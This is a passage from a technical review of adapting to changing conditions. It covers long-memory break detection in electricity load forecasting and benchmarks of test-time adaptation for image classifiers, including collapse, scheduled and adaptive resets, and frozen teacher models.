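*Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling* (Nikseresht, 2026) analyses the same effect in electricity demand forecasts. The forecast errors have long memory, meaning the correlation between errors on different days falls as a power of the time between them, much more slowly than exponentially. A forecaster can therefore predict the next error from past ones, but a lasting shift in demand then looks like a run of correlated errors and gradually enters the forecast.

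The parameter d, between 0 and 0.5, measures the strength of the memory. After k days, the share of a shift that still shows in the new errors is approximately

k^(−d)/Γ(1 − d),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The evidence grows with the sum of the squares of these shares, and the detector raises an alarm when it reaches log A, where A is the minimum average time to a false alarm in days. The table uses five years for A and measures shifts in standard deviations (SD) of the part of the daily error that past errors can't predict.

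| d | Share left after 10 days | Share left after 100 days | Delay for a shift of 1 SD | Delay for a shift of 2 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 16 days | 4 days |
| 0.2 | 54% | 34% | 67 days | 8 days |
| 0.3 | 38% | 19% | 350 days | 14 days |

Stronger memory greatly lengthens the delay, but the total extra squared error before the alarm stays at about 2 log A times the variance of the unpredictable part. With A at five years, that is about 15 times the variance, whatever the values of d and the shift. As with exponential forgetting, the evidence is proportional to the extra error, so the detector takes longer to reach its limit when the errors are smaller.

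This result assumes normally distributed errors with a known correlation pattern, and it is exact only as A becomes very large. In Nikseresht's simulations, average delays were 5% to 55% longer than the formula predicts. The result also applies only to squared error in forecasts one day ahead, not to losses that penalise shortages more than surpluses.

The working detector also tests only for shifts that began in the last 60 days. Nikseresht chose this window to detect shifts of at least two standard deviations. Judging by the table, the detector would probably miss a shift of one standard deviation when d is 0.2 or more.

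Nikseresht tested the system on electricity demand in New England and in the area served by PJM, a grid operator in the Mid-Atlantic United States. For PJM, the detector raised an alarm on 5 April 2020 and dated the shift to 9 March, 27 days earlier. It estimated a fall of 3.9 gigawatts, about 4% of average demand. In New England, it raised 11 alarms in nine years. For eight, the estimated date of the change was within days of a documented event, mostly severe storms.

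The alarms made almost no difference to accuracy. The average error for PJM was 2.13% with the detector and 2.12% without it, and in New England it was 1.53% either way. The forecasts had already adjusted to most of each shift using recent errors. Nikseresht therefore recommends the detector as a way to tell operators when demand shifted and by how much.

An operator who needs earlier alarms can monitor something that doesn't adapt, such as the errors of a frozen copy of the model. DARLING similarly reserves some episodes for detection and never trains on them. A frozen model's errors keep showing the full shift, but they also show slow drift and ordinary long memory. In Nikseresht's simulations without any shift, a detector that treated long-memory errors (d = 0.3) as independent raised its first false alarm after 75 days on average. At the same alarm level, the version that accounted for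 memory averaged at least 1,813 days.

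## Image classifiers that adapt without labels: collapse and resets

MELO can weight its memory lengths by their past errors because each day's demand is known soon afterwards. A classifier that names the objects in a car's camera images may never receive a correct answer, so its operator can't measure its errors after release or use them to decide how much it should remember.

In test-time adaptation, a classifier adjusts itself to incoming images while in use. The images have no labels, but they still show when conditions have changed, for example when fog sets in. Adapting often helps at first, but Press, Schneider and colleagues showed in *RDumb* (2023) that most of the leading methods eventually did worse than a classifier that never adapted.

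### How a classifier learns from its own predictions

The usual test model is ResNet-50, a neural network trained on ImageNet, a labelled collection of photographs, to sort images into 1,000 classes. New images arrive in batches, typically of 64. Adaptation can change the network in two ways.

The first concerns the mean and spread that the network uses to rescale its internal signals. It normally takes these statistics from its training data, but it can recompute them from each new batch. Recomputing them works like using a window of 64 images, because nothing carries over to the next batch.

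The second is entropy minimization, which changes some of the network's weights. For each image, the classifier assigns a probability p_c to every class c. The entropy of these probabilities is

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c.

The entropy of a prediction is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. After each batch, a method called Tent adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the average entropy, which makes the predictions more confident. Tent changes only about 53,000 of the network's 25.5 million parameters, but the changes accumulate from batch to batch and never fade.

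Confident predictions are more often correct than uncertain ones, so strengthening the confident ones can move the boundary between two classes into the gap between those classes. But the method strengthens wrong predictions in the same way as correct ones.

### A two-class example

Suppose a classifier gives each image a score and calculates the probability of "dog" as 1/(1 + e^(−score)). It labels images with positive scores as dogs and the rest as cats. Normally cats score −1 and dogs score 1. Dim light raises every score by 0.5, so cats score −0.5 and dogs score 1.5. The classifier still labels every image correctly.

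Now let the classifier reduce entropy by adding an adjustable constant b to all scores. An image with score s and dog probability p pushes b by an amount proportional to

s·p(1 − p).

With equal numbers of cats and dogs, b rises at first because each dog pushes it up by 0.224 and each cat pushes it down by only 0.118. The table shows what follows for this mix if each step changes b by the average push.

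| Steps | Dog probability for cats | Dog probability for dogs | Average entropy | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 82% | 0.57 | 100% |
| 3 | 42% | 84% | 0.56 | 100% |
| 7 | 50.3% | 88% | 0.53 | 50% |
| 10 | 59% | 91% | 0.49 | 50% |

By the seventh step, the cats' scores have become positive, so the classifier labels them as dogs. From then on, the cat images also push b up, and nothing pushes it back down. The classifier becomes increasingly confident that every image shows a dog. The entropy falls throughout, so it doesn't reveal that half the labels are now wrong.

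With 1,000 classes, the same feedback can lead a network to assign nearly all images to just a few labels. Press and colleagues call a model collapsed once its accuracy falls below that of the unadapted model.

### A benchmark of 7.5 million images

Earlier tests used at most several hundred thousand images, too few to show how some methods perform in the long run. Press and colleagues built a benchmark with 7.5 million images per run. They apply two corruptions, such as blur and snow, to each photograph and gradually weaken one while strengthening the other. They choose the strengths so that an unadapted ResNet-50 keeps roughly the same accuracy throughout a run, about 34% at the Easy level, 17% at Medium and 2% at Hard. Each level has nine runs, one for each combination of three corruption orders and three speeds of change.

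Tent and three of the other methods, RPL, SLR and CPL, train on the model's own predictions with different loss functions. The remaining methods include some protection against errors:

- ETA minimizes entropy but ignores images with very uncertain predictions and images whose predictions resemble the average so far.
- EATA adds a penalty to ETA for moving the weights away from their original values.
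- CoTTA learns from a slowly changing copy of the model and returns a random 0.1% of the weights to their original values after every batch.
- RDumb is ETA with a full reset to the original weights every 1,000 batches, or about 117 times per run.

The table shows the percentage of correct labels.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Batch statistics only | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
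| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| RPL | 7.5 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| SLR | 22.2 | 7.7 | 0.7 |
| CPL | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| CoTTA | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Five methods collapsed at every level, and ETA collapsed at two. Recomputing the batch statistics without changing the weights did better than all six, and only EATA and RDumb improved on it.

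EATA's protection also failed with a vision transformer, a different type of network. On the Medium level, EATA's accuracy was 38.5%, compared with 42.0% without adaptation and 50.2% for RDumb. RDumb was more accurate than EATA on seven of nine networks, by an average of 4.5 percentage points, and trailed it by about a quarter of a point on the other two.

CoTTA fails even though it returns each weight to its original value once every 1,000 batches on average, as often as RDumb does. It never restores all the weights at once, so the ones it leaves alone still produce wrong predictions, which may be enough to pull the restored ones back towards collapse.

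### Early gains and later losses

Resets work because classifiers adapt quickly and deteriorate more slowly. When Press and colleagues kept the corruption fixed, ETA's accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 batches, and then gradually fell. A reset therefore requires a short period of readaptation but removes errors that would otherwise keep accumulating.

On the data used to choose the interval, accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 batches, 46.7% with one every 1,000 and 46.4% with one every 2,000. Within this range, resetting too often reduced accuracy more than waiting too long. This comparison required labels, which an operator would not have for new conditions.

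A small simulation with two classes shows why an early gain in accuracy may not last. With moderate noise unrelated to the class, entropy minimization improved accuracy and then kept it high. With stronger noise, accuracy rose and then collapsed, because the model could reduce entropy further by basing confident predictions on the noise. The weights also kept growing, but in the full-size network the growth became visible only after accuracy had collapsed, so it would be a poor warning sign.

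Collapse is not inevitable, however. On a simpler benchmark with ten classes, Tent had not collapsed after 100 million images.

### Resetting when predictions concentrate

A fixed schedule resets the model regardless of how well it is working. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) compared RDumb's accuracy in the ten batches before and after each reset on the Hard level. About 40% of the resets reduced accuracy, by an average of 11.6 percentage points. The others raised it by an average of 4.3 points.

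Accuracy therefore fell after only some resets, although the paper's main text suggests it fell after all of them. The average immediate effect of a reset was still a loss of about 2 points. After a fall, the model needed an average of 214 batches to regain its earlier accuracy. The paper concludes that recovery takes up a fifth of all batches, but the share should be closer to 9% because only 40% of resets caused a fall.

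Their method, Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR), looks for an unusual concentration of predictions on a few classes. After each batch it does the following:

1. Average the network's raw class scores over the batch, convert the averages into probabilities p_c and calculate the concentration C = Σ p_c ln p_c.
2. Compare C with its running average over past batches.
3. If C is no higher than this average, update the average and continue adapting.
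4. If C is higher, reset part of the network.

This concentration is the negative of the entropy formula, applied to the whole batch instead of a single image. With 1,000 classes, it is −6.9 when the probabilities are equal, −2.3 when they are spread evenly over ten classes and 0 when one class has all the probability. In the two-class example, entropy per image fell as the classifier collapsed, but the concentration would have risen.

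A reset restores at least half of the layers, starting from the output, because earlier research found that wrong labels damage those layers first. The share of layers reset is 0.5 plus 20 times the amount by which C exceeds its running average, so ASR resets 70% of them when the excess is 0.01 and all of them when it is 0.025 or more. ASR also pulls weights that mattered for earlier images back towards their average past values, so a reset loses less of what the model has learned.

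The running average's memory length depends on how often the adapted and original networks disagree. With the published settings for ResNet-50, it is about 13 batches when they disagree on half the images and 67 batches when they disagree on 90%. After a reset, the average restarts at −6.2, above its usual level, to prevent another reset straight away.

Lim and colleagues tested ASR on the benchmark of changing corruptions with several underlying methods, including ROID, which mixes some of the original weights back in as it adapts. The table again shows the percentage of correct labels.

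| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETA | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
| ETA, full resets every 1,000 batches | 49.5 | 39.4 | 9.8 |
| ETA, ASR | 51.2 | 41.9 | 17.1 |
| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| ROID, full resets every 1,000 batches | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 |
| ROID, ASR | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

ASR helped most on the Hard level, where the paper reports a 44% relative improvement over the best earlier method, from 15.4% to 22.2% correct (6.8 percentage points). On the other levels, ASR beat scheduled resets by 1.7 to 2.7 points. ETA reached 19.0% on the Medium level in this paper but only 1.1% in the 2023 study, so the figures depend partly on how researchers implement a method.

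Most of ROID's improvement came from the new reset rule. In a separate comparison, average accuracy over the three levels was 33.9% for ROID alone, 34.5% with scheduled full resets, 37.3% with ASR's resets alone and 38.3% with the complete method. The timing of the resets and the number of layers reset both mattered. The complete method's accuracy fell to 35.9% when it reset at the best fixed interval tested, 20,000 batches, and to 35.4% when it always reset every layer.

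When the researchers combined an interval of 1,000 batches with ASR's other parts, the method averaged only 7.7%, although the same interval had worked well for RDumb. An operator therefore can't assume that a good schedule for one method will suit another.

Scheduled resets can also fail to match the timing of the shifts. In one Hard run where each corruption lasted a random length of time, scheduled resets lowered ROID's accuracy from 16.5% to 16.0%, while ASR raised it to 21.6%.

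ASR is slower than ROID alone, taking 0.200 seconds per batch instead of 0.125. The researchers chose its settings using a small part of the Hard benchmark, and the settings differed between ResNet-50 and the vision transformer. The same settings gave good results on other data, but an operator with a different network would have no labels to check them against.

### A teacher that never changes

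Many methods use a second copy of the network to stabilize adaptation. One copy, the student, adjusts its weights to match the predictions of the other, the teacher, on altered versions of the same images. The teacher starts with the original weights and then averages in the student's weights by exponential forgetting, with forgetting factor β.

Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* that this only delays collapse. With the usual β of 0.999, the teacher has a memory length of 1,000 batches. The original weights make up 37% of the average after 1,000 batches, but only 0.7% after 5,000. From then on, the teacher is almost entirely an average of past versions of the student, so it inherits their errors, and the next version is trained on them.

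Raising β to 0.9999 makes the memory ten times longer, but the original weights' contribution would still fall below 0.001% over a run of 7.5 million images. In a test that repeated the same corruptions, CoTTA with this setting did better than the proposed alternative for 20 rounds but was behind by the end of 100, so a test of ordinary length would have favoured CoTTA.

The alternative is to set β to 1, so that the teacher's weights never change, and to use the student's predictions. The teacher still makes mistakes on unfamiliar images, but these mistakes do not grow as the student changes. The student can become more accurate than the teacher because it learns to give consistent predictions for different versions of an image.

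Sójka and colleagues changed four existing methods in this way and tested them on the Medium level of the 2023 benchmark and on four other datasets, each repeated 20 times. Two of these have natural differences in style, such as drawings and paintings, instead of artificial corruptions. The table shows the percentage of correct labels with batches of 64.

| Method | Five datasets, moving teacher | Five datasets, frozen teacher | 2023 benchmark, moving teacher | 2023 benchmark, frozen teacher |
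|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaContrast | 38.2 | 50.4 | 2.4 | 23.6 |
| CoTTA | 42.7 | 45.1 | 8.3 | 26.3 |
| RoTTA | 38.1 | 46.1 | 1.1 | 21.7 |
| PETAL | 41.1 | 44.5 | 13.1 | 16.3 |

Freezing the teacher prevented most collapses. Across both batch sizes tested, accuracy fell at least one percentage point below the unadapted model's in 21 of 40 cases with a moving teacher and in 3 of 40 with a frozen one. The share of images that the original model labelled correctly but the adapted model got wrong grew in most tests with a moving teacher and stayed stable with a frozen one.

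But even stable adaptation was not always worthwhile. Recomputing the batch statistics alone gave an average of 46.4% on the five datasets and 27.3% on the 2023 benchmark. Of the four methods, only AdaContrast with a frozen teacher had a higher average on the five datasets, and none did better on the 2023 benchmark.

The paper also criticizes RDumb for sharp falls in accuracy after its resets. With batches of 64, RDumb still had the highest average accuracy, 53.3%. Batches of ten make the statistics noisier and require more updates. With these, RDumb averaged 46.2% and AdaContrast with a frozen teacher averaged 48.8%. With a frozen teacher, there is also no reset interval to choose.

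The main drawback of freezing the teacher is slower adaptation. On repeated ImageNet corruptions, it reduced CoTTA's accuracy from 52.8% to 35.4%. Letting the teacher change during the first round and then freezing it gave 45.0%. But on a dataset that includes clip art and sketches, this compromise lowered CoTTA's accuracy from 56.0% to 49.1%. The best time to freeze the teacher therefore depends on the data, as does the best reset interval.

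### When the images do not shift

These long tests all use corrupted or otherwise unfamiliar images, so they provide only indirect evidence about ordinary ones. ETA's gradual decline under a fixed corruption shows that an adapting classifier can get worse even when conditions stay the same. Once it has adjusted to those conditions, further updates bring little benefit, but errors can still accumulate.

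The two-class example indicates when this is dangerous. Without the dim light, cats score −1 and dogs score 1, so their pushes cancel out and b stays at zero. But each label has a probability of only 73%, so if a batch with more dogs than cats moves b slightly upwards, the next balanced batch moves it further. Balanced batches increase small errors in b when each label has a probability below about 82%, and correct them above that level. Classifiers are usually more confident on images like those they trained on, so collapse is probably less likely on such images, but a long run of images from one class could still cause it.

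Recomputing the batch statistics can't cause this kind of collapse, but it can add noise. In Sójka and colleagues' test on clip art, sketches and similar images, the unadapted model classified 54.7% of images correctly. Accuracy was 54.4% with statistics from batches of 64 and 49.6% with batches of ten. When the images have not shifted, the original statistics are already suitable, so replacing them adds noise with no clear benefit.

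Needless resets are less harmful here than in forecasting, where they discard good data. If the images still resemble the training data, a full reset returns the classifier to weights that suit them. RDumb therefore confines the damage from unnecessary adaptation to one interval between resets, even if no one notices the damage. Resets are more likely to do harm when a shift has lasted and the classifier has adapted well to it. This may explain why scheduled resets slightly lowered ROID's accuracy on the Easy and Medium levels.

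ASR would also reset a classifier on unshifted images. Its rule has no margin for random variation, so as the running average falls towards the normal level of concentration, an ordinary batch will eventually exceed that average. Lim and colleagues argue that these false alarms do no harm, and in one test with corrupted images, a lower threshold caused more false alarms but improved accuracy. However, ASR may restore only the layers nearest the output, so errors in earlier layers can remain until a larger alarm resets those layers too.

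A frozen teacher continuously protects the student by pulling it towards predictions that were good on the training data. It does not return the student's weights to their original values, so some unnecessary change can remain.

All three protections rely on the original classifier, which becomes less reliable as conditions move further from its training data. None of them can detect a change in the correct label for the same image. If a factory began to reject a kind of scratch that it used to accept, the images would look the same as before and the classifier would remain confident.

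Even a small labelled sample would help with both problems. With 200 labelled images and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. A sample of this size is enough to detect most of the collapses in these tests, but not a loss of one or two points from adapting when nothing has changed.
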